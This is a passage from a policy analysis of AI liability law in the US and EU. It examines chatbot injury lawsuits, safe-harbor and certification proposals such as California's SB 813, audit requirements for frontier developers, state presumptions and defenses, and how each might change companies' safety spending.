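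| February 2026 | OpenAI promised to refer more threats to the police | Press reports about the Tumbler Ridge shooting |

The evidence that lawsuits prompted safety changes is strongest in the first two rows, where Character.AI acted within days of being sued. When the Raines sued OpenAI, the company admitted the same day that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it announced parental controls a week later. The features addressed what the parents had complained about.

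Yet Meta changed its rules after a press report, and OpenAI changed its policy on police referrals two months before the Tumbler Ridge families went to federal court. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. But the company was being sued and had good reason not to credit its opponents, so its explanation is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't influence the ban.

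These pressures may be impossible to separate, because the lawsuits helped create the other pressures. Newspapers reported the families' complaints in detail. Three parents testified in the Senate in September 2025, and California's chatbot law, signed the next month, requires companion chatbots to follow a protocol when users express suicidal thoughts. Most likely, the lawsuits sped up changes and influenced their content, mainly by making individual cases public rather than by making damages predictable. A safe harbor that kept such cases out of court could also remove that publicity.

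It is also unclear how much safer the changes made anyone. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health. OpenAI graded the answers itself, and the figure does not measure injuries. Teenagers can also give a false age or move to another chatbot.

### Warnings in place of safer design

Case-by-case review can reward low-effort precautions as well as effective ones. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley gave an early version of this warning in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), urging courts to consider what design choices their rulings would encourage. The risk is that companies will add disclaimers without changing the model.

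In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI replied that the journalist knew the statement was false and that it had warned users about invented facts in its terms of use, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of those warnings. Walters had also suffered no financial loss, so the ruling would not necessarily protect a company whose chatbot caused someone to lose a job.

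The developer in the earlier example spent $3 million on safety when it faced demanding courts. Suppose a free disclaimer defeated three-quarters of the claims that would otherwise succeed. The disclaimer would in effect be a safe harbor, though nobody had designed it as one, and the developer would do best by spending $1 million. The chance of an accident would then rise from 3.5 to 6 percent.

Courts are less likely to accept a disclaimer when a product physically injures someone. Under the Restatement on products liability, a warning generally does not excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design.

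Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. One example is an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Penalties for broken promises make the remaining promises more believable, but they also tempt companies to avoid penalties by promising less.

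### Insurers limit their exposure

Many businesses that use AI may already be insured for the harm it causes because their policies do not mention AI, but insurers are preparing to exclude that harm. The data company Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, issued exclusions for generative AI with a January 2026 edition date, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and the category that includes defamation. The insurer Berkley has an even wider exclusion for policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes.

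The number of insurers that have adopted these exclusions is not yet known. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects the exclusions to spread rapidly, though she thinks some insurers will charge more for the risk instead. She points to the growth in lawsuits. The broker Gallagher counted 137 percent more AI-related suits in 2025 than in 2024. Few of those suits resemble Raine. Patent and copyright claims made up 23 percent, and the "personal injury" category, at 10 percent, consists largely of privacy complaints.

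An insurance exclusion makes a company with ample assets pay for its own accidents, which gives it more reason to take care than a policy whose price doesn't depend on its precautions. A small deployer that cannot pay doesn't get that incentive. Its victims go uncompensated, and it loses an insurer that might have required safeguards.

### Should the matter stay with the courts?

Trial lawyers who oppose safe harbors argue that courts can already take a good safety standard into account. A developer that followed one can show this to the jury, which will usually count this in the developer's favor if the standard addressed the danger in question. On this view, immunity changes the result mainly when the standard was poor or the company ignored a risk it didn't cover, and in those cases the injured person should win.

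Developers reply that a jury's verdict comes too late to guide them. The record so far supports their complaint. Two years after Garcia sued, no ruling in the leading cases has set out what adequate testing of a chatbot involves. But companies add to the uncertainty when they settle, as Character Technologies did. In theory, uncertainty about what courts will require can lead to either too much care or too little, and nobody has measured which has happened in AI.

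The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would write the trial lawyers' position into federal law. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let an injured person sue the developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

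Under the bill, as under the Restatements, compliance with safety rules is evidence but does not settle the case. A system that violates an applicable safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses.

Several of the bill's provisions would ease difficulties that plaintiffs now face. The bill's definition of design includes a model's unexpected behaviors, so a developer could not argue that it never designed the behavior that caused the harm. A court could infer a defect without anyone identifying the fault inside the model, if the injury is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it. Developers could not use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. Warnings would remain lawful, though the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.

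Durbin and Hawley argue that companies will put safety ahead of a quick release if they expect to pay for injuries, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The bill would strengthen that incentive chiefly by making claims easier to bring and prove. According to its findings, the bill would also make results more predictable for developers, but it would do so only partly. A developer would know that its model is a product and that compliance gives no immunity, but it would still have to guess what a jury will consider a reasonable alternative design. States could also add stronger protections, so the developer might face several standards.

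Two more senators joined the bill in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but Congress has not passed it. Other members have since taken up similar ideas. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to design AI products safely (Rozen 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The act would matter most to people such as the Tumbler Ridge families, who never agreed to a chatbot's terms of use and had no chance to read its warnings.

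## What became of proposals to give certified AI developers immunity?

Dean Ball had proposed protecting some AI developers from lawsuits, whereas Durbin, Hawley and Trahan wanted to make developers easier to sue. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom and at the Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets. Under the plan in his 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, licensed private bodies would certify developers, and nobody could sue a certified developer over what users did with its models. California legislators took up a version of the idea that spring.

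### How the bargain would work

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private certifiers, ideally several. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards, audit its clients once a year, and withdraw protection from any that failed to meet them. Developers could choose whether to join. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the safe harbor, so the plan would mainly protect developers from claims of ordinary carelessness.

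Ball foresaw that developers might flock to the most lenient certifier, so if the commission revoked a certifier's license, every client would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, five developers that take no care have a 41 percent chance of at least one accident among them in a year, against 18 percent if all five spend the right amount. Joining the careless group rather than the careful one would more than double a developer's chance of losing protection because of an accident.

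The threat of revocation works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. Revocation would punish careful developers for another company's failure, and Ball himself calls it a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct. The threat would also deter less if clients could quickly get a certificate from another certifier.

### Why Ball distrusted lawsuits

Ball accepts that developers should address misuse. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, he writes, it would be unjust to leave the whole problem to the police and the taxpayer. But he objects to letting judges and juries decide afterward what the developer should have done.

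In his main argument, Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. A power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not because a customer used electricity to commit a crime. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable, and Ball thinks this test does not work for a product that can help with almost any human activity.

Ball adds that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the US developer Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in injury litigation, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

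The comparison with the telephone is weaker than it looks because a developer trains the model that produces the answer, while a telephone company does not write what callers say. Ball lists watching for illicit requests and making models harder to trick among the tasks that only a frontier developer can take the lead on. The vaccine program also pays the people it stops from suing, but Ball's plan includes no such fund. Someone harmed by the misuse of a certified model could still sue the user, who might have no money or be impossible to find.

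### The limits he accepted

Ball's safe harbor covers only misuse by others. A developer would still be liable if a model escaped from the developer's test environment and defrauded people, and would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection statutes.

Courts would have to decide what counts as misuse. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues partly that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. If breaking the terms is misuse, a safe harbor like Ball's might have ended his parents' claims; otherwise, it would not cover many of the suits that developers now face.

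Ball also suggests two weaker versions. One would give full protection only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Someone would have to estimate the damage before any trial, and Ball suggests that the statute name a neutral party to do so. The other would replace immunity with that presumption for all claims, though Ball accepts that some developers might then decline to join.

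Critics objected that the threat of liability makes companies look for dangers that no technical standard yet covers. Ball replied that firms tend to ignore risks large enough to bankrupt them. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it is a fair point about catastrophes. But it also weakens the case for immunity, because a developer that ignores the prospect of a ruinous lawsuit will not do much to earn protection from one.

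### SB 813 as first written

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March 2025 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a plan for certifying AI. Fathom sponsored the new bill and told legislators that it was one of the few organizations likely to qualify as a certifier.

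The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes a version of the bill under which the state attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If a certified model or application injured someone or damaged property, its certification would be an affirmative defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

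The bill's defense went well beyond Ball's proposal. It covered accidents as well as misuse, and it protected deployers and users as well as developers. It also protected reckless developers, who would have lost the safe harbor under Ball's plan. The defendant had to prove only that the certificate was in force at the time of the injury, so the defense came close to full immunity.

The certifiers would face little oversight. The attorney general had to designate at least one certifier and could not modify an applicant's plan. Each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry and report the result.

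### The hearing of April 2025

According to the committee's analysis, a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks once it had met the certifier's minimum. The analysis predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety and lower standards as certifiers competed for clients. Deployers would also be better off not examining a certified system closely, because what they learned might later be used to show intent.

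The committee's analysis contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for safety, whereas the committee expected developers to treat SB 813's certification standard as a maximum. Developers could legally do more than certification required, but the prediction was reasonable because mortgage lenders and company executives had both clustered at the limits of their safe harbors.

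A coalition of consumer, technology and children's groups tested the bill with an extreme case, in which an armed drone with certified software mistakenly brought down a passenger plane. Under the bill, the developer's protection depended only on whether the certificate was in force at the time of the accident. The developer would be protected even if the attorney general was already removing the certifier and the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate.

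In a joint letter of support, academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could update their standards more quickly while still answering to the government. This is a good argument for using private experts, but not for letting their approval end an injured person's claim.

Business groups also opposed the bill, even though their members could have received immunity under it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were undefined and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies and thought the bill gave industry too small a role. Immunity may also have seemed less valuable at the time, because the Raines did not sue OpenAI until four months after the hearing.

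McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, and the committee passed the bill 10 to 0. Deployers lost all protection. The presumption would end as soon as the injured person introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Someone suing for negligence has to bring evidence of carelessness anyway, so the bill had lost most of its value to developers within five weeks of its first AI version.

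### How the last protection disappeared

| Version of SB 813 | Who would do the checking | Effect on an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certifiers that the attorney general designates | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The same | Weak presumption of due care, for developers only |
| January 2026 | IVOs that a new state commission designates | None |
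| July 2026 | Auditors and IVOs using the commission's standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 | IVOs that an existing state agency designates | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The January 5, 2026 version of the bill no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists that version's provisions, none of which protects developers. The analysis does not explain the change. Its cost estimate still describes the presumption and warns that the presumption could lead to more claims and more complicated trials, the opposite of what a safe harbor is meant to do.

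The most likely explanation is that such a weak presumption offered developers little but still gave consumer groups a reason to fight the bill. The trial lawyers and the coalition behind the drone example were still listed as opponents in January. By July they were no longer listed, and several children's and privacy groups had registered their support, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

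Business groups still objected after the protection was removed. TechNet complained in January, correctly, that the framework "lacks clear incentives", since taking part no longer gave developers any protection in court. In July it warned that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes and that companies could face conflicting definitions of good practice. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-person commission could know enough about AI in fields as different as medicine and transport. The legislature later dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency.

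The July version would have had the commission write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and another for systems that did substantially better. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked this design because it would give developers that exceeded the minimum a credible way to show it. The final law dropped both levels.

### What the final law does

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, together with the bill that created the auditor registry. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still opposed both laws at the signing, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, and the agency has until January 2028 to set out how an auditor can become an IVO.

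The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer or deployer to hire an IVO. Failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This is close to the ordinary US rule that compliance is evidence of care. Lawyers may still argue about which audits count. The July version had a commission publish safety standards, but the final law mainly has the agency publish criteria for choosing IVOs, while working groups help identify standards. The provision does not specify which side an audit helps, so a developer can show the jury a favorable report, and an injured person can use an unfavorable one to prove that the developer knew about a flaw.

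Most developers would therefore gain little in court from an assessment. For example, the developer that faces demanding courts and spends $3 million on safety has a 20 percent chance of being held liable after an accident and expects to pay $700,000 in damages. If a good report halved that chance, the developer would save $350,000. But Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the most basic audit of a frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000.

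Under the first version of SB 813, careless developers had the most to gain from a certificate. The final law avoids that problem because a careless developer would gain nothing from an honest report and so would not take part. For the same reason, the law is unlikely to change the behavior of the companies that take the least care.

### Reputation, contracts and insurance

Developers still have other reasons to take part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. Ball also expected reputation to matter, especially for developers that want to sell to companies in regulated industries, and thought a good reputation might be worth far more than avoiding a fine.

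The final law does little to strengthen these rewards. Earlier versions would have had IVOs certify models, but the final version does not, so a developer can advertise that an IVO assessed its model but has no official certificate to show. The agency must also state that it does not endorse any AI system. The law does not require state agencies to prefer assessed systems when they buy software.

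Insurance may become a stronger incentive. An insurer that trusted an IVO's report could charge an assessed developer less, or cover harms it would otherwise exclude. Ball has argued that insurers avoid AI because they lack the data to price the risk. Assessments could supply some of that data, but only if insurers can see the reports and compare them with later claims. SB 813 doesn't require either, and although each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods, the summary need not include what the IVO found at any company.

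Sen. Jerry McNerney still presents the law as a major step. In his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he says California is taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act. The law may matter most as preparation, since a legislature that later requires assessments will have a list of qualified assessors.

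### Congress makes the audits compulsory

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already included such a requirement in a discussion draft released in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would make frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a federally licensed IVO. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says they would have to do so twice a year.

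Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates from July and provides for two kinds of review. A frontier developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own published safety plan. One that had spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue would also need an IVO to judge whether the plan was good enough.

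At least every six months, an IVO would send a report of its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weakness, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. Developers that broke these rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

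The sections that impose these duties do not protect the developer from lawsuits in return. Ball needed immunity to persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme, but a compulsory scheme needs no such incentive, so it can impose costs above the $3.7 million that a developer facing demanding courts would pay for immunity. Some leading companies had also come to accept compulsory rules by then. In 2024 Anthropic wanted to develop outside testing gradually, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests and for the power to block unsafe models. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed Illinois SB 315, which requires yearly audits.

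The bill's test of adequacy would be a poor basis for immunity in any case, because a developer could meet it and still be negligent by the ordinary legal standard. An IVO would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that brings $50 million in benefits and has a 2 percent chance of causing $2 billion in harm, an expected loss of $40 million, would pass. An IVO might still recommend a $5 million safeguard that would halve the risk, but the model would pass without it. Since the safeguard would prevent $20 million in expected harm, leaving it out would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula.

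### Immunity for the IVO

The broad immunity in the FRONTIER Act belongs to the IVO. Nobody could sue an IVO under federal or state law if a catastrophic risk came about from a model it had assessed while licensed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. So an IVO that deliberately ignored a flaw could not be sued if the result was a billion dollars of property damage and no injuries.

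There is a case for giving assessors some protection, since the threat of damages might drive good ones out of the field. But the bill protects even careless licensed IVOs, which goes further than the limited protection Brundage and colleagues suggested. Their condition was that somebody must remain liable for the harm, and the bill meets it only if the developer can still be sued.

An IVO's main penalty for a bad assessment would be losing its license. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the license if models the IVO verified failed to meet the bill's test, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This would encourage IVOs to report real problems but could also lead them to issue more false warnings, as credit rating agencies did after the Dodd-Frank Act.

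### Have audits separated from immunity?

Proposals to give certified developers immunity have largely been dropped in California and in the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions. Under the first version of California's SB 813, a certificate would have been almost enough to defeat an injured person's lawsuit. The final law treats an audit as evidence, and the federal bill would require developers to be audited. Some other proposals, including the federal RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444, still offer developers protection, but they tie it to the documents a developer publishes.

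AI companies' latest promises to the federal government also involve auditors. These promises are voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. An agreement between companies and the White House cannot take away anyone else's right to sue.

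Congress could take that right away without mentioning a safe harbor. The June draft has a section titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", and most injury claims arise under state law. If an AI law overrode state requirements in words like those that blocked the lawsuit in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a developer that had passed its federal audits could argue that a jury may not hold it to a higher standard. If the argument succeeded, the developer would have much of the immunity that California refused to grant. Congress can prevent this by stating in the law that injury claims survive. That would preserve the combination of a required minimum and liability, which did best in the example of three developers.

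## What do protections short of full immunity do?

California dropped both immunity and the weak presumption that briefly replaced it, but other legislatures have offered firms partial protection. The example of the developer facing demanding courts shows how partial protection might affect safety spending. Suppose a certificate requires $1 million of effective care and halves the chance that a court holds the developer liable after an accident. The table gives the developer's total cost in millions of dollars.

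| Spending on care | No protection | Chance of liability halved | Full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no certificate) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.35 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.16 | 4.0 |

If a certificate halves the developer's chance of being held liable, the developer spends $2 million on safety, which is the right amount. It would spend $1 million under full immunity and $3 million with no protection, because it would overspend to avoid liability. The certificate weakens that motive without removing it. Any cut in the chance of liability between about 24 and 70 percent gives the same result.

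The three rules could rank differently with other numbers. Under the lax courts, the developer already spends only $1 million, and the certificate doesn't change that, but it halves what victims can expect to recover. If the certificate required $2 million instead, the developer would spend $2 million under either set of courts.

Immunity at $2 million did that too. The two protections differ when the requirement is too low for a particular firm, such as the developer whose accident would do $300 million of harm. That developer stops at $2 million under immunity, but spends the $3 million it should under half protection with demanding courts, because it still expects to pay for some of the harm.

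Half protection also gives developers less reason to seek a worthless certificate. If the $1 million of useless documents from the earlier example only halve the chance of liability, a developer facing demanding courts does better to skip them and keep spending $3 million on real precautions. If the courts are lax, however, it does better to prepare the documents and drop its precautions, which costs $3.0 million in total instead of $3.1 million.

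In practice, a presumption would not cut every firm's liability by the same proportion, and a developer with poor records might gain more from it than one with good ones. AI laws that use these protections address this problem in very different ways, and some don't address it at all.

### Texas rewards firms for finding violations

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect in January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system intended to encourage suicide. The state attorney general enforces the bans, and injured people cannot sue under the act. The attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties, which range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the firm could have cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

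Under the act, courts presume that a firm used reasonable care. This presumption cannot encourage anyone to be careful, because firms do not have to do anything to earn it. It may not matter much anyway, because the main bans depend on what a firm intended rather than how careful it was.

A second protection does depend on conduct. A firm is not liable if it discovers a violation by testing, receiving feedback, following state agencies' guidelines, or conducting an internal review. For internal review, the firm must also substantially comply with a recognized risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* describes this as a safe harbor for companies that discover potential violations through their own efforts. The law's wording is broader, since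 feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred also counts.

This gives firms a reason to look for problems, which full immunity does not. But the clause does not require a firm to repair what it finds, or to tell anyone. Read literally, it would protect a developer that found a violation through testing in March and left it in place until June, though a court might be reluctant to read it that way. A firm also usually knows its own intentions without testing, so the defense makes more sense for a large company where one team has built something that management never approved.

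These protections apply only when the state sues under the AI act. On October 23, 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). The AI act's defenses do not cover such claims, however closely a company follows NIST's framework. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton wants an order that would keep minors off the product and require OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator. If he wins, a judge will have required one company to undergo the kind of outside review that California left voluntary.

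### Colorado's presumption never reached a court

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In a suit by the attorney general, the court would presume that a deployer had taken such care if it had carried out the act's specific duties, which included running a risk management program, assessing each system every year and notifying the people affected.

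A firm that had broken the act could still raise an affirmative defense. It had to prove that it had found and cured the violation through adversarial testing, internal review or feedback it had encouraged. It also had to otherwise comply with NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. The Texas clause did not require a cure. Separately, developers had to notify the attorney general of any discrimination they discovered within 90 days.

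The presumption and the defense protected a deployer only against one public official, who might never have investigated it. A rejected job applicant could still have sued the employer under ordinary discrimination law.

The state never put the act into effect. Legislators had been working to revise it since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of reasonable care, the presumption, and the defense based on risk frameworks. It requires developers to give deployers documentation about their systems. Deployers must give notice that they use such a system, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and offer human review on request where that is commercially reasonable. Complying with these requirements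 "is not a defense to" a violation of any other law.

The replacement does contain some small safe harbors. For example, a deployer satisfies the duty to give advance notice by keeping a prominent public notice where consumers will see it. This fits the lesson of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model better than the original act did, because anyone can check whether a notice is there. Discrimination, which is much harder to check, stays under the general law. But the new act also no longer requires deployers to run a risk program or assess their systems every year.

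Firms that break Colorado's new act usually get 60 days to cure the violation. The attorney general can skip this cure period if the violation was knowing or repeated, and the provision expires in January 2030. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered and how many firms failed to cure their violations in time. Colorado could learn from these reports whether firms use the cure period to fix honest mistakes or wait for a notice before complying.

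The act is due to apply from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date on November 20 (*A view from DC*, 2026).

The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, but businesses are already asking for firmer protection. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that the statement does not bind the office and gives firms nothing concrete to plan around. He asks for a delay of at least twelve months, a grace period or staged deadlines. If the office cannot grant a binding delay, he wants the leniency written into the rules, with a chance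 to cure violations. He is right that firms cannot rely on an official's discretion. But the uncertainty is also useful, because a firm that does not know how far the leniency extends has less reason to go right up to its limit.

### Utah makes a firm keep its own promises

The operative text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) creates an affirmative defense for suppliers of mental-health chatbots, although the bill's summary lists "rebuttable presumptions". To use the defense, a supplier must have a written policy covering fifteen procedures, file the policy with a state agency, document how it built the chatbot, and show that it was complying with the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation.

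Some of the procedures are demanding. Licensed therapists must help develop the chatbot, and the supplier must test it before release and regularly afterward to ensure that using it is no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional. Nobody has a settled way to compare those risks. The statute does not require the agency to approve the policy, so any dispute over whether the testing was good enough would come only after a complaint.

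The last element of the defense should discourage empty paperwork, because a supplier that files a good policy and ignores it has no protection. But it also gives suppliers a reason to promise as little as the fifteen procedures allow. Suppose one supplier promises to review risky conversations within an hour and another promises to do so within a day. If both take three hours, only the first loses its defense. Penalties for broken safety pledges similarly give companies a reason to pledge less.

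The defense is also narrow, applying only to alleged violations of two subsections of Utah's licensing law, on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, such as practicing without a license. A supplier could not use it against injury claims, such as a family's lawsuit over a suicide, or against a state fine for selling users' health information. The defense mainly reassures suppliers that regulators will not treat a careful chatbot as an unlicensed therapist. Its wording was the same a year later in the Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots*.

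### Two presumptions in European law

The European Union's AI Act contains a much broader presumption. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet general requirements on matters like accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 40, regulators presume that a system meets these requirements if it follows a harmonized standard. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A developer may comply another way but must then show that its method is good enough.

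This protects firms mainly from regulators, and even then only partly. Under Article 82, a national authority can order changes to a system that meets all the rules but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. This power makes an outdated standard less dangerous, provided the authority learns of the problem in time.

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Lawmakers put off the duties largely because the standards were not ready, even though firms could legally comply without them. The wait for a safe harbor therefore delayed the requirements for all firms,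 including those that could have met them some other way.

People injured by AI rely on a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Makers are strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, property damage or certain other losses.

Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the maker has to rebut this. Meeting every requirement does not create a presumption in the maker's favor. The court considers safety requirements along with everything else, and compliance is a complete defense only if the law required the maker to include the defect. A developer therefore has a strong reason to meet the AI Act's requirements and some reason to go beyond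 them.

The directive also lets a court order a maker to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has shown a plausible claim. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person may need to show only that one was likely. These rules shift the risk of uncertainty onto the maker, whereas an American presumption of due care would leave it with the injured person.

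In most member states, makers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is what the field knew, so a developer gains nothing by choosing not to read the research. It is hard to predict how courts will apply this defense to AI. A developer could argue that nobody can yet discover most flaws inside a large model, and the injured person could answer that the particular failure was easy to find by testing.

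### What happened when polluters reported themselves

Before Texas and Colorado wrote defenses for firms that find their own violations, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered polluters similar protection through its 1995 audit policy, revised in 2000. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, pays none of the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense. If the company meets every condition except systematic discovery, that part falls by 75 percent. Repeat offenses and violations that caused serious harm do not qualify. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule.

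*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections away from these facilities, and the results suggest that this trust was justified. But companies chose whether to report, so some may already have been improving.

Short and Toffel's earlier paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined when such programs work, using industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record. A discount for self-reporting therefore worked best alongside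 inspections, and did least for the firms that most needed to improve.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a developer finds a violation that carries a $1 million penalty, and reporting it would cut the penalty by 75 percent, to $250,000. Staying silent costs, on average, $1 million multiplied by the chance of discovery, so reporting saves money only if that chance is above one in four. Few regulators inspect AI systems closely enough to make it that high. Reporting might also alert injured people, whose claims the discount does not reduce.

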